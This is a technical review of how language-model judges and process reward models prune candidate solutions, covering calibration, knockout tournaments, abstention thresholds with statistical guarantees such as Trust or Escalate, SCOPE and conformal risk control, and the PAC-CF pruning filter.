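Many tree searches use a process reward model (PRM), a pointwise judge trained to score each step of a solution. Developers often read the score as the probability that continuing from that step will lead to a correct answer. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested this interpretation on two sets of maths problems. They had six language models write solutions, restarted each solution many times from its intermediate steps, and counted how often the continuations reached the correct answer.

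Their main PRM, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, was usually too optimistic. Its ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500, which has problems of mixed difficulty, and from 0.24 to 0.51 on the harder AIME problems. For one of the models, R1-Qwen-7B, overestimates accounted for 97% of the squared error on AIME.

A process reward model (PRM) scores a partial solution without taking into account which model will finish it. A strong model might complete a half-written proof that a weak model would fail to finish, but the PRM gives the proof the same score in both cases.

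As Park and colleagues point out, optimism doesn't matter if the search only ranks partial solutions. It matters when a pipeline uses the score to decide how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. To get at least one success with probability C, the pipeline needs

n ≥ log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

For C = 0.99, that means 2 attempts if p is 0.9 and 44 if p is 0.1. If the PRM estimates p at 0.9 when it is actually 0.1, the pipeline stops after 2 attempts, in effect discarding the other 42 untried, and has only a 19% chance of finding a correct answer.

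Park and colleagues tested this with a limit of 64 attempts per question. The pipeline used the PRM's score for the question alone to set the number of attempts, then used the PRM to choose among the answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 for four of the six models.

| Model | One attempt | All 64 attempts | Adaptive, raw scores | Adaptive, calibrated scores | Share of attempts used, calibrated |
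|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 36% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 31% |

With raw scores, the pipeline made about one attempt per question, and accuracy was no better than without the PRM. With calibrated scores, it kept most of the benefit of 64 attempts while making between a quarter and two-thirds as many. On AIME, it used at least 91% of the attempts for every model, so it saved very few.

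The calibration method takes account of the asymmetry between the two errors. Park and colleagues retrained the PRM to give three estimates of the success probability: a low one that the truth should fall below only 10% of the time, a middle one, and a high one. If r is the estimate and p is the measured success rate, the loss for the low estimate is

0.1 × max(0, p − r) + 0.9 × max(0, r − p)

Overestimating p carries nine times the penalty of underestimating it by the same amount. The pipeline uses a low estimate of p to set the number of attempts, so errors in the estimate mostly waste computation rather than lose answers.

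Later work suggests that this calibration is hard to reproduce. In *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026), Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald confirmed the overestimation and tested two corrections: their own version of Park's method and a different one based on optimal transport. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, both left an ECE of more than 0.42, while Park's team had reported 0.07. The two teams' figures before correction also differed (0.77 and 0.51), so their set-ups were evidently different. Ma and colleagues add that a correction can't give useful estimates if the PRM ranks solutions badly.

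### When early pruning hurts

Park and colleagues' results also allow a comparison between pruning early and pruning late, although they don't discuss it. With the fixed limit of 64, they ran a beam search, in which the PRM repeatedly deletes partial solutions, and a simple selection among 64 complete answers.

On MATH500, beam search was more accurate than selection among complete answers for all four ordinary models, but less accurate for both reasoning models. With beam search, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 53.6%, while R1-Llama-8B's fell from 82.4% to 70.2% and R1-Qwen-7B's fell from 86.4% to 82.8%.

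A possible explanation is that reasoning models often make a mistake and correct it later. If a PRM deletes a partial solution right after the mistake, the correction is never generated. This is a conjecture, because the experiment wasn't designed to test it and the two methods differ in other ways. It would still be sensible to measure a PRM's false-prune rate separately for each model whose solutions it will judge.

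### Knockouts between complete answers

A knockout checks the final answer only a few times. With eight candidates, the winner has to win just three matches. Guan and Du found that their panel of judges preferred the correct answer in 78.4% to 92.3% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one, depending on the task and the model.

At the lower figure, a single correct answer among eight wins all three matches with probability 0.784³ = 0.48. If two of the eight are correct, the chance that one of them wins rises to 0.71, and if four are correct, to 0.91. These figures assume random pairings and independent matches. Early elimination rarely mattered in Guan and Du's tests because most problems had several correct candidates. The knockout is weakest on the hardest problems, where the generating model is likely to produce only one correct answer.

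Adding candidates makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but a correct answer then has to win more matches. If only one of 64 candidates is correct, it must win six matches in a row, which at the same rate happens only 23% of the time.

A knockout also deletes an option in every match, whether or not the judge is confident. In Guan and Du's version, a judge can return a verdict of no preference, and if the votes are tied, the program picks the winner at random. To delete only on confident verdicts, a pipeline would have to let both candidates advance when the judge is not confident, which takes more matches.

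In a knockout tournament, the candidates eliminated first are compared the fewest times. Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Knockout LLM Assessment*, used knockouts to grade university exam answers and translations, averaging the scores each text received over its matches. First-round losers had only one match. On the exams, their grades correlated less strongly with experts' grades (0.48) than those of answers that advanced (0.56). On translations the pattern was reversed (0.23 for first-round losers and 0.15 for those that advanced), so further comparisons don't always make the scores more accurate.

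### Filtering training data

Wrongly discarding an option does less harm in a training set than in a search, because a model learns from thousands of examples and can usually do without any one of them. But errors still compound if a filter has several tests. If an example must pass on five subscores, and the judge wrongly fails good examples on each one 5% of the time, the filter deletes about 23% of the good examples, assuming the errors are independent.

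If a judge wrongly deletes good examples at random, the developer can collect more. The greater danger is that it deletes some kinds more often than others, which changes the mix. Suppose 200 of 1,000 good examples are hard, and the judge deletes 60% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones. That leaves 80 hard examples and 720 easy ones, so the share of hard examples falls from 20% to 10%. Collecting more data through the same filter won't restore that share.

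Doubtful examples survive a rule that deletes an example only when the judge is confident it is bad, but not a rule that keeps an example only when the judge is confident it is good. A well-calibrated judge is less confident about hard or unusual examples, so the second rule removes more of them even when the judge makes no outright mistakes. Direct measurements of this effect seem to be scarce.

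### Do the same options always lose?

A second run can help if the judge's wrong deletions are random, but not if they are systematic. Suppose a judge deletes the good option at 5% of checks, and a good path must pass ten checks. If the errors are random, the path survives 60% of the time, and at least one of three runs succeeds 94% of the time.

Now suppose that the same average false-prune rate of 5% comes from a judge that never deletes the good option on nine problems out of ten, but deletes it half the time on the tenth. It solves about 90% of the problems on the first run, which looks much better. But on the remaining problems, the good path survives about one run in a thousand, so two more runs solve almost none of them.

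The correct answer to the tenth problem might be short, plain or unusually phrased, or it might be hedged with phrases such as "I think" or "probably". A judge model may be biased against hedging, since Leng and colleagues found that reward models preferred responses that stated high confidence to identical ones that stated low confidence.

In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) tested a judge on 5,120 short factual questions and answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Half of the answers were assertive and half were hedged, and half were correct. A small pilot had suggested that the judge heavily penalized hedged answers when it scored them one at a time. But the penalty almost disappeared after they repaired the templates that produced the answers and added quality checks. The judge was then right 99.8% of the time, with no meaningful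 difference between the two styles.

However, when the judge compared two equally correct answers that differed only in style, it chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases. Datta and Baitalik describe this preference as specific to their task and method, and warn against treating it as a general bias against hedging.

A judge's preference for confident answers over hedged ones does no harm in a single run when both answers are correct. But if the judge filters training data by keeping the winner of each pair, it would remove nearly every hedged answer, even though each verdict is defensible. A model trained on the remaining answers could then learn to sound certain regardless of its actual confidence.

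A preference for assertive answers could also cause false prunes on harder questions. The judge in this test nearly always identified the correct answers, so style mattered only in ties. If a judge can't identify which of two answers is correct, it may choose by style and discard a hedged correct answer in favor of an assertive wrong one. Datta and Baitalik's questions were too easy to show whether this happens. A developer can check by adding hedging phrases to correct answers from their own pipeline, leaving the incorrect ones assertive, and counting how many verdicts change.

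## Can a judge that abstains guarantee its error rate?

In selective prediction, a pipeline accepts a verdict only when the judge's confidence reaches a threshold, and the judge abstains otherwise. With enough labelled verdicts, a developer can set the threshold so that the error rate among accepted verdicts probably stays below a chosen limit. But that limit applies to the average over all accepted verdicts, and the judge can still be wrong about the best option much more often than that.

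### Coverage and selective error

The idea comes from early machines that read printed characters. In the 1950s C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should refuse to name a character. Suppose a mistake costs 1, refusing costs d, and the machine's best guess has probability p of being right. Guessing costs 1 − p on average, so the machine should guess only if

1 − p ≤ d

If a mistake is 100 times as bad as abstaining, a judge should answer only when the probability that its answer is right is at least 99%. This rule works with the true probability, but a judge's raw confidence rarely matches it. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied selective prediction to deep neural networks and used labelled data to set the confidence threshold, so they didn't have to trust the network's own probabilities.

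Two numbers describe any threshold λ. Coverage is the share of verdicts that the pipeline accepts, and selective error is the share of those that are wrong:

coverage = P(confidence ≥ λ)

selective error = P(verdict is wrong | confidence ≥ λ)

The overconfident judge in the earlier example has a selective error of 25% at full coverage. If the pipeline accepts only verdicts given with 99% confidence, coverage falls to 50% and selective error to 10%. Plotting selective error against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. Luo and colleagues trained the ranking model described earlier to reduce the area under this curve.

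### Why the obvious thresholds fail

Accepting only verdicts with at least 90% confidence, the obvious rule for a 10% error limit, doesn't guarantee that limit. In the SCOPE tests, this rule left Qwen2.5-7B with 25.1% errors on MT-Bench at 91% coverage. *Trust or Escalate* tested a similar rule with GPT-4-turbo on 1,000 random splits of the data. On the TL;DR summaries, the accepted verdicts reached the target of 90% agreement with people in 42% of the splits. On Chatbot Arena, where the target was 85%, they reached it in 0.1% of the splits.

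A more careful developer might label some verdicts and pick the lowest threshold at which at most 10% of the accepted ones are wrong, but this doesn't guarantee an error rate of 10% or less on new verdicts. The error rate in a sample can be lower than the true rate by chance, and a search over many thresholds tends to pick one where it is. When Badshah and colleagues tested this rule, the average error on new verdicts exceeded 10% for all twelve combinations of judge and benchmark, reaching 12.4% in the worst case. In *Trust or Escalate*, GPT-4-turbo with a threshold chosen this way met its target in only about half of the splits.

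### An exact bound, tested from the strictest threshold down

*Trust or Escalate* allows for luck by replacing the observed error rate with an upper bound on the true one. The developer chooses a target error rate α and a probability δ of missing it, then takes four steps:

1. Label a sample of comparisons, and record the judge's verdict and confidence for each.
2. Start at a strict threshold. Count the n verdicts that pass it and the w of them that are wrong.
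3. Find the highest true error rate R at which w or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least δ.
4. If this R is at most α, lower the threshold and repeat. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

In symbols, the bound in the third step is

R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ w) ≥ δ

Here is an invented example with α and δ both at 10%.

| Threshold | Verdicts accepted | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound |
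|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 5.6% |
| 0.97 | 70 | 2 | 2.9% | 7.4% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.90 | 140 | 10 | 7.1% | 10.8% |

The developer would use 0.95. At 0.90 the observed error is below 10%, but 140 verdicts are too few to rule out a true error rate above 10%.

An unsafe threshold, meaning one whose true error is too high, passes its test with probability at most δ. A developer who tested fifty thresholds and kept the best would have up to fifty chances to make this mistake. Testing in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure leaves only one chance, because the procedure can go wrong only if the first unsafe threshold it reaches passes. Geifman and El-Yaniv instead divided δ among the thresholds (the Bonferroni correction), which usually makes each test much stricter.

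Low error targets take many labels. Even if none of the accepted verdicts is wrong, the bound falls below α only when

n ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

With δ at 10%, a target error rate of 10% requires 22 accepted verdicts without an error, a target of 5% requires 45, and a target of 1% requires 230. If the first threshold lets through fewer, the procedure stops before accepting anything.

### Cascades of judges

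When a cheap judge abstains, a stronger one can evaluate the same comparison. *Trust or Escalate* sets a threshold for the cheapest judge, removes the labelled comparisons that this judge accepts, and uses the rest to set the next judge's threshold. With three judges, it sets each threshold so that the chance of that judge's error rate exceeding α is at most δ/3. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates, so it can exceed α only if at least one of theirs does, and the chance of that is at most δ.

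The cascade ran from Mistral-7B through GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4-turbo, with 500 labelled comparisons and δ set to 10%. It used Simulated Annotators, the method that shows the judge several sets of labelled examples.

| Test | Target agreement | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Both success rates are close to the promised 90%. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-turbo supplied only 17.5% of the verdicts, but the saving depends on the baseline. Compared with asking GPT-4 once about every pair, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much with five simulated annotators and 0.66 times as much with one. Using one annotator lowered coverage by only 2.3 points, so the extra annotators added little.

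For an 80% target, the cascade with one annotator covered 77.6% of the pairs at about a fifth of GPT-4's cost. A cascade without GPT-4 covered 68.3% at about an eighth. Weak judges can therefore meet a target by abstaining more often, provided their confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

### SCOPE's running budget

SCOPE, from Badshah and colleagues, sets the threshold with simpler arithmetic. It goes through the labelled verdicts from most to least confident, adding α to a running total for each correct verdict and subtracting 1 − α for each wrong one. It then chooses the lowest confidence threshold at which the total is at least 1.

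With k accepted verdicts, of which w are wrong, the balance is α(k − w) − (1 − α)w, or αk − w. Requiring it to be at least 1 is the same as requiring

(w + 1) / k ≤ α

In other words, SCOPE adds one imaginary error to the real ones before it compares the error rate with the target.

Suppose a developer has 20 labelled verdicts, ranked by confidence, and a target error rate of 20%. Each right verdict adds 0.2 to the score and each wrong one subtracts 0.8. Verdicts 7, 12, 16, 18 and 20 are wrong.

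| Verdicts accepted | Wrong | Balance | At least 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | 0.4 | No |
| 11 | 1 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 12 | 2 | 0.4 | No |
| 15 | 2 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 17 | 3 | 0.4 | No |
| 20 | 5 | −1.0 | No |

The balance reaches 1 for the last time at 15 verdicts, so SCOPE sets the threshold at the confidence of the fifteenth. Two of those 15 verdicts (13.3%) are wrong. The rule without the imaginary error would accept 17. With δ at 10% and a 20% target, the exact bound would accept none, because it needs at least 11 verdicts without an error and the seventh is wrong.

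SCOPE also continues after a failure. The balance drops below 1 at the seventh verdict, recovers at the tenth, drops again at the twelfth and recovers at the fifteenth. The procedure in *Trust or Escalate* would stop at the first drop.

### A guarantee for one calibration, or for the average

*Trust or Escalate* guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a developer who calibrates once will get a threshold that meets the target error rate. SCOPE guarantees that the error rate meets the target on average over many possible calibration sets, so an average of 10% could mean that half of all developers get 5% and the other half get 15%.

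Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE on a judge fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. On MT-Bench, the judge's error rate averaged 9.8% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the results were spread symmetrically around that average, nearly half of the splits exceeded the 10% target, some of them only because the test sets were small. The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* is more useful to a developer who calibrates once and then deletes thousands of options.

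SCOPE's guarantee also fails for some judges. If a judge is wrong 20% of the time at every level of confidence, no threshold can meet a 10% target, so SCOPE should always abstain. But the ten most confident labelled verdicts will all be right in about 11% of calibration sets (0.8¹⁰), which is enough to bring the balance to 1. On average, 20% of the verdicts SCOPE accepts from this judge will be wrong. The published proof swaps a new case with a labelled one while holding the threshold fixed. That isn't valid, because SCOPE fitted the threshold only to the labelled cases.

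The method that SCOPE adapts has a stricter requirement, that the loss never rises as the threshold tightens. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves an on-average guarantee under this condition and shows that without it the guarantee can fail by any amount. Selective error doesn't meet the condition, because a stricter threshold may remove mostly right verdicts and leave the wrong ones.

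Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, analyses a rule very similar to SCOPE's and adds a term for instability. For n labelled cases and a target below 50%, his argument gives

P(accepted and wrong) ≤ α × P(accepted) + β

β = 2(1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

Here K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one case is removed from the data. With 1,000 labelled cases, a 10% target and an average K of 10, β is 0.018. The bound on the error rate among accepted verdicts exceeds the target by β divided by coverage, which is 3.6 points at 50% coverage and 36 points at 5%. Angelopoulos omits this division from his final result, but his proof doesn't support the omission. K should be small for a judge that ranks its verdicts well, so the guarantee is weakest for judges that rank them poorly, where it is most needed.

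A developer can limit the instability by testing only a short list of thresholds. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that the amount by which the error rate can exceed its target grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds tested and shrinks as the labelled set grows.

Another solution is to control a different quantity. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, combine several judges and limit accepted errors as a share of all comparisons, including those on which the panel abstains. A stricter threshold can never raise this share, so the original guarantee applies. For a single judge, the rule becomes

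(w + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n now counts every labelled comparison. In the example with 20 verdicts, it would accept 17.

This guarantee is weaker for accepted verdicts alone. With a 10% target and 40% coverage, up to a quarter of them could be wrong. The guarantee's advantage for pruning is that it limits how often a comparison ends in a wrong deletion, however many verdicts the judge accepts.

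### What validity costs

With Bidirectional Preference Entropy as the signal, SCOPE's average error was between 9.7% and 9.9% in all twelve main tests, below its 10% target. The table shows its coverage at that target.

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
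| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

A judge that is already accurate enough can guarantee its error rate while rarely abstaining. On RewardBench, Qwen2.5-32B was wrong on only 10.6% of all pairs, so it rarely had to abstain. On MT-Bench, even the best judge abstained on almost half of the pairs.

Stricter targets reduce coverage far more. At a 5% target, coverage on MT-Bench fell to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-70B and 1.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. On JudgeBench, at the 10% target, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 2.3% of the pairs and Qwen2.5-14B accepted 11.4%. The reported error for Qwen2.5-7B on JudgeBench is 5.2%, but this average seems to count splits with no accepted verdicts as having no errors, so it is a poor measure of how often the accepted verdicts were wrong.

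Small calibration sets also reduce coverage, but not by much. With 50 labelled comparisons, coverage on MT-Bench ranged from 19% to 47%. With 200, coverage was close to its final level.

Badshah and colleagues also ran the method from *Trust or Escalate* on MT-Bench with single judges, and its coverage was only 17% to 23%. This gap comes partly from the stronger guarantee and partly from the coarse vote count they used as the confidence signal. The exact bound works with any signal, so a developer could combine it with Bidirectional Preference Entropy and probably get coverage between that of the two methods.

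### Retrieving evidence before abstaining

A judge may be unsure because it lacks a fact that a web search could supply. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested pointwise judges that decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If the judge's confidence falls below a threshold, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. If its confidence in the new verdict falls below a second threshold, the judge abstains.

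With Qwen3-8B as the judge and a target error rate of 20%, retrieval raised coverage from 7% to 82% on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, coverage rose from 5% to 74%. The average error rate stayed below the target in every test.

However, the guarantee doesn't cover those thresholds, because the exact bound holds for a pair chosen in advance and the system searched up to a million pairs for the one with the highest coverage. When Badshah and colleagues corrected for the search by dividing δ among all the pairs, coverage fell to 5% on NQ-Open and 30% on HotpotQA. That correction is far too strict, since neighbouring pairs accept nearly the same verdicts. On each dataset, a valid method could reach coverage somewhere between the corrected and uncorrected figures.

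It is also unclear how much the retrieved evidence contributed. When the judge was asked to check its own verdict without new evidence, coverage on HotpotQA reached only 7%. But the retrieval prompt reached 57% even when the space for search results was left empty. Badshah and colleagues overlook this result when they write that no control without retrieval exceeded 7%. Much of the gain on HotpotQA may therefore come from changing the prompt.

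### Accepted verdicts and the best option

Suppose a pipeline accepts 1,000 verdicts, of which 100 involve the best option. The judge gets 40 of those 100 wrong and 10 of the other 900. In total, 50 verdicts are wrong, so the pipeline exactly meets a 5% error target. But the best option loses 40% of its accepted comparisons.

None of the guarantees above rules this out, because each limits an average over all comparisons. To protect the best option, a developer has to calibrate on comparisons that involve it, and so needs to know which option is best on each labelled problem.

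For the same reason, a judge can meet its target overall and still exceed it on hard problems.

### When the pipeline changes

All these methods assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the labelled comparisons together with the future ones would not change their joint distribution. The exact bound also requires the cases to be independent. Badshah and colleagues tested what happens when exchangeability fails by setting SCOPE's threshold on one benchmark and applying it to another. With a 10% target, thresholds from RewardBench led to error rates of 15% to 20% on the two harder benchmarks. Thresholds from the harder benchmarks kept errors on RewardBench to between 3.5% and 6.7%, but the judge abstained more often than necessary.

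*Trust or Escalate* reports a more reassuring result. Its method was calibrated on responses from some chatbots and tested on responses from others, and it still met its targets in more than 90% of the splits. Coverage at the 85% target was 55.4%, compared with 63.2% in the ordinary test. But the splits were random, so the two groups of chatbots were similar on average. A developer who replaces the generator usually picks a better model, whose mistakes may be harder to spot.

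Changing the judge's prompt can also break exchangeability. New web results can too, but that risk may be smaller. Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches on two datasets about three months later. Many of the pages had changed, but errors stayed below the target with the old thresholds.

Earlier pruning is a less obvious cause. The later rounds of a knockout are probably harder than the first, and the first-round threshold determines which options reach them. Developers can deal with this by working through the rounds in order, much as the cascade does with its judges. They fix the first threshold, run the pipeline on labelled problems, and calibrate the second threshold on the comparisons that reach the second round.

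Errors on comparisons from the same problem also tend to occur together. Seven comparisons among eight answers to one problem may all depend on whether the judge understands that problem, so 700 labelled verdicts from 100 problems provide less information than 700 from separate problems. The binomial formula treats the verdicts as independent and gives an upper bound on the error rate that is too low. Using one randomly chosen comparison per problem avoids this but leaves the other labels unused.

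### Agreement with the labels

The error rate in a guarantee is the rate of disagreement with the labels. If the labels contain random mistakes, the methods become stricter. Suppose the judge's true error is e and a share ε of the labels is flipped at random. The judge then appears to be wrong at a rate of

e(1 − ε) + (1 − e)ε

With 5% of the labels flipped, a judge needs a true error of about 5.6% or less to appear to meet a 10% target. With 10% flipped, it would need to make no errors. SCOPE's results fit this well. With 5% of the calibration labels flipped, true errors fell to between 4.6% and 5.6%, and Llama-3.1-70B's coverage on MT-Bench dropped from 54.8% to 14.7%. With 20% flipped, almost no verdicts passed.

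Mistakes that the labels and the judge share have the opposite effect. If the annotators and the judge both prefer a polished wrong proof to a plain correct one, the judge's verdict counts as right. The pipeline can then meet its target while deleting correct proofs, and more labels from the same annotators won't reveal the problem.

The labelling method can matter as much as the judge. In the retrieval study, a 7-billion-parameter language model produced the main labels by comparing each answer with reference answers. With these labels, Qwen3-14B's coverage on NQ-Open was 56% at a 15% target. Coverage was zero when a program instead checked for an exact match with the reference text, because correct answers in different words counted as wrong.

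An answer key or tests can provide better labels for maths and code, but some comparisons on open-ended tasks may have no clear answer. In *Trust or Escalate*, the cascade abstained more often on pairs that people also disagreed about. On average, 82% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs where it abstained, compared with 90% on pairs it accepted.

### What happens to an option when the judge abstains

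In Cheng and colleagues' method, the panel returns one response when it is confident and both when it abstains. A pruning pipeline should likewise keep both options when the judge abstains. It can then compare them again later, gather more evidence or pass them to a stronger judge.

Abstaining makes pruning much slower. In a knockout with eight candidates and 50% coverage, the four first-round matches would remove only two candidates on average instead of four. After three rounds, three or four candidates would remain instead of one, and probably more if coverage falls as the comparisons get harder.

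Many pipelines can't keep that many options. A beam search limited to four branches has to drop the rest, whether or not the judge is confident. If it fills the last places by the judge's ranking, it deletes options based on verdicts the judge would have abstained from, and no guarantee about accepted verdicts covers those deletions. The guarantee can cover every deletion only if the pipeline can keep more options when the judge abstains, and the developer has to plan for that.

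## Which pruning rules protect the best option?

Limiting the share of wrong verdicts doesn't protect the best option, because the best option may still be among those judged wrongly. Two recent methods set their thresholds by checking whether a good option survives. Three others choose more varied survivors, re-score doubtful options before dropping them, or let the search undo its choices. None of the five guarantees that the best option survives every step of a pruning search, although a developer with labelled tasks can come fairly close to that guarantee.

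### A limit on the gap to the leader

Qian and colleagues designed PAC-CF as a filter that developers can add to an existing tree search. It deletes an option only if its score falls far enough below the highest score among the alternatives. To work out how far is enough, a developer needs tasks whose solutions a program can check:

1. Run the search on each task without the filter, and record the scores every time it compares possible next steps.
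2. When the search ends, mark the viable options.
3. For each comparison with at least one viable option, subtract the highest score among the viable options from the highest score overall. The gap is zero if the leader is viable.
4. Keep only the largest gap from each task.
5. Sort these gaps and choose a high quantile as the threshold τ.

From then on, the filter deletes option a if

score(leader) − score(a) > τ

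With n tasks and a target of Q, τ is the ⌈(n + 1)Q⌉-th smallest gap. Qian and colleagues used 60 tasks and a target of 95%, so τ was the 58th smallest gap, or the third largest. If a new task is exchangeable with those 60, its largest gap is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is at most τ is at least 58/61, or 95.1%. A 95% target requires at least 19 tasks, and a 99% target at least 99.

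Step 4 makes the rule suitable for a long search, where even a small false-prune rate compounds. Because PAC-CF uses the worst gap on each task, its 95% figure applies to all the comparisons on the path together.

In the earlier Game of 24 example, the only step that led to a solution scored 76, behind two dead ends at 82 and 80. It trailed the top score by 6 points, so PAC-CF keeps it if τ is at least 6. In the real tests on this game, τ was between 20 and 50, depending on the search, so the filter would have kept all three steps. PAC-CF doesn't correct the judge's ranking, and it protects the right step only by also keeping wrong ones with similar scores.

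A less reliable judge needs a higher threshold for deleting options. With Ministral-3-14B as the judge, several thresholds were 85 or 90 on a scale of 0 to 100. At 90, the filter deletes an option only if the top option scores above 90 and the option itself scores below 10.

A few difficult tasks can determine the threshold, τ. When Qian and colleagues lowered the target from 95% to 90%, τ moved only from the 58th gap to the 55th, but for one search on Blocksworld, a test of planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks, this reduced τ from 90 to 15. Across all five Blocksworld searches, with the largest budget, the 90% target reduced requests to the model by 22% but lowered the success rate by 7.8 percentage points.

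### Less work, but mixed results

The main tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the Game of 24, Blocksworld, and GTA, a benchmark of planning with software tools. Qian and colleagues ran five search programs with and without the filter, allowing 100, 200, 300 or 500 requests per task. The table shows how many points the filter added to the success rate or, for GTA, to a plan-quality score.

| Requests allowed | Game of 24 | Blocksworld | GTA | Average | Average without ToolTree |
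|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.0 | +3.0 | +1.2 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| 200 | −1.0 | +2.2 | +1.2 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| 300 | −1.6 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| 500 | −1.8 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +0.2 | −0.9 |

The filter cut the average number of requests by 6% to 9% and the average number of tokens by 7% to 10% across all budgets. The average gain in quality was clearly above zero only at the two smallest budgets. On the Game of 24, the filter lowered quality somewhat, and the change was clearly below zero at the two largest budgets.

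The filter probably helps more when the budget is small, because each deletion frees requests for better branches. With 500 requests, the search can often explore those branches anyway, so deletion helps less and still risks discarding the best option.

Much of the average gain came from ToolTree, one of the five searches. ToolTree normally keeps a fixed number of top-scoring options, and PAC-CF replaced that rule. In the other four, the filter added a deletion step before the search's own ranking. The tests therefore support replacing a fixed cut-off with a gap more strongly than adding deletions to a search that works without them. With Ministral-3-14B as the judge, the filter still saved work, but the average change in quality was between +0.1 and −0.6 points.

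### The path after pruning

PAC-CF's guarantee covers the path of the original search. Once the filter deletes an option, the search uses its requests elsewhere and reaches partial solutions it would not otherwise have reached. These partial solutions may have larger gaps than any in the calibration data.

Qian and colleagues point this out and checked how much it mattered. With a budget of 100 requests, they looked at filtered runs that encountered at least one viable option. In 97.5% of those runs on the Game of 24 and 99.8% on Blocksworld, the filter kept at least one viable option in every comparison that had one. The change of path therefore seems to have done little damage in these domains.

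A developer can test this by fixing τ, running the filtered search on fresh labelled tasks, and counting the tasks on which it deletes every viable option in at least one comparison. The exact bound from the previous section then applies to the pipeline as it will run.

Another limitation is that only one viable option has to survive, and it needn't be the best. Qian and colleagues applied their thresholds to recorded searches on the Game of 24. For a search called LevinTS, the filter would have deleted 7.3% of viable options but 4.6% of all options, so it would have deleted viable options at a higher rate than dead ends. Yet at least one viable option would have survived every comparison on 75 of 80 tasks, close to the 95% target. Keeping one viable option is enough for a puzzle where any solution will do, but not for a pipeline that needs the shortest proof or the cheapest plan.

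The threshold also depends on the judge, the search and the domain, so a developer who changes any of them has to calibrate again. The labels can be hard to get too, because in most domains nobody can be certain that an abandoned branch was a dead end. The Game of 24 is an exception, since a program can check every continuation.

### Shortlists for many candidates

A pipeline that chooses among complete answers usually needs the single best one. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start with a shortlist and choose a single answer from it only if the judge is confident enough.

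They use two stages because confidence is harder to interpret when many options share the probability. Suppose a judge has 20 answers to choose from. In one case it gives its favourite 30% and spreads the rest evenly, so no rival has more than 4%. In another it gives its favourite 40% and a close rival 38%. The favourite in the second case has the higher confidence, but the judge barely prefers it to its rival.

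Li and colleagues measured the problem by comparing 20 confidence thresholds in pairs. A stricter threshold should give better agreement with people. For Qwen2.5-72B on the TL;DR summaries, it gave worse agreement in 14% of the pairs with five candidates and in 34% with 20. If confidence were unrelated to agreement, the figure would be about 50%. Llama-3-8B came close to that on Chatbot Arena, with 46%.

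The first stage uses the same quantile method as PAC-CF, but with ranks instead of score gaps. For each labelled prompt, the developer records where the judge ranked the answer that people preferred. With 99 prompts and a 90% target, the developer sorts these ranks from best to worst and takes the 90th. If the judge ranked the preferred answer first on 58 prompts, second on 20 and third on 13, the 90th value is 3. The pipeline then keeps the judge's top three answers to each new prompt, which include the preferred answer with at least 90% probability, assuming only that the new and labelled prompts are exchangeable.

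In the second stage, the judge's confidence is the margin between its top two answers on the shortlist. The developer sets a threshold on this margin with the exact bound from *Trust or Escalate*, using only the labelled prompts whose preferred answer is on the shortlist. If the shortlist includes the preferred answer at least 90% of the time, and the choice from it is then right at least 90% of the time, the final answer should be right at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

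For that last step, Li and colleagues assume that a larger margin never makes a miss more likely. They need this assumption because the 10% limit on misses is an average over all prompts, but the pipeline makes a final choice only on prompts with a large margin, where the shortlist could miss more often. They support the assumption with experiments but do not prove it.

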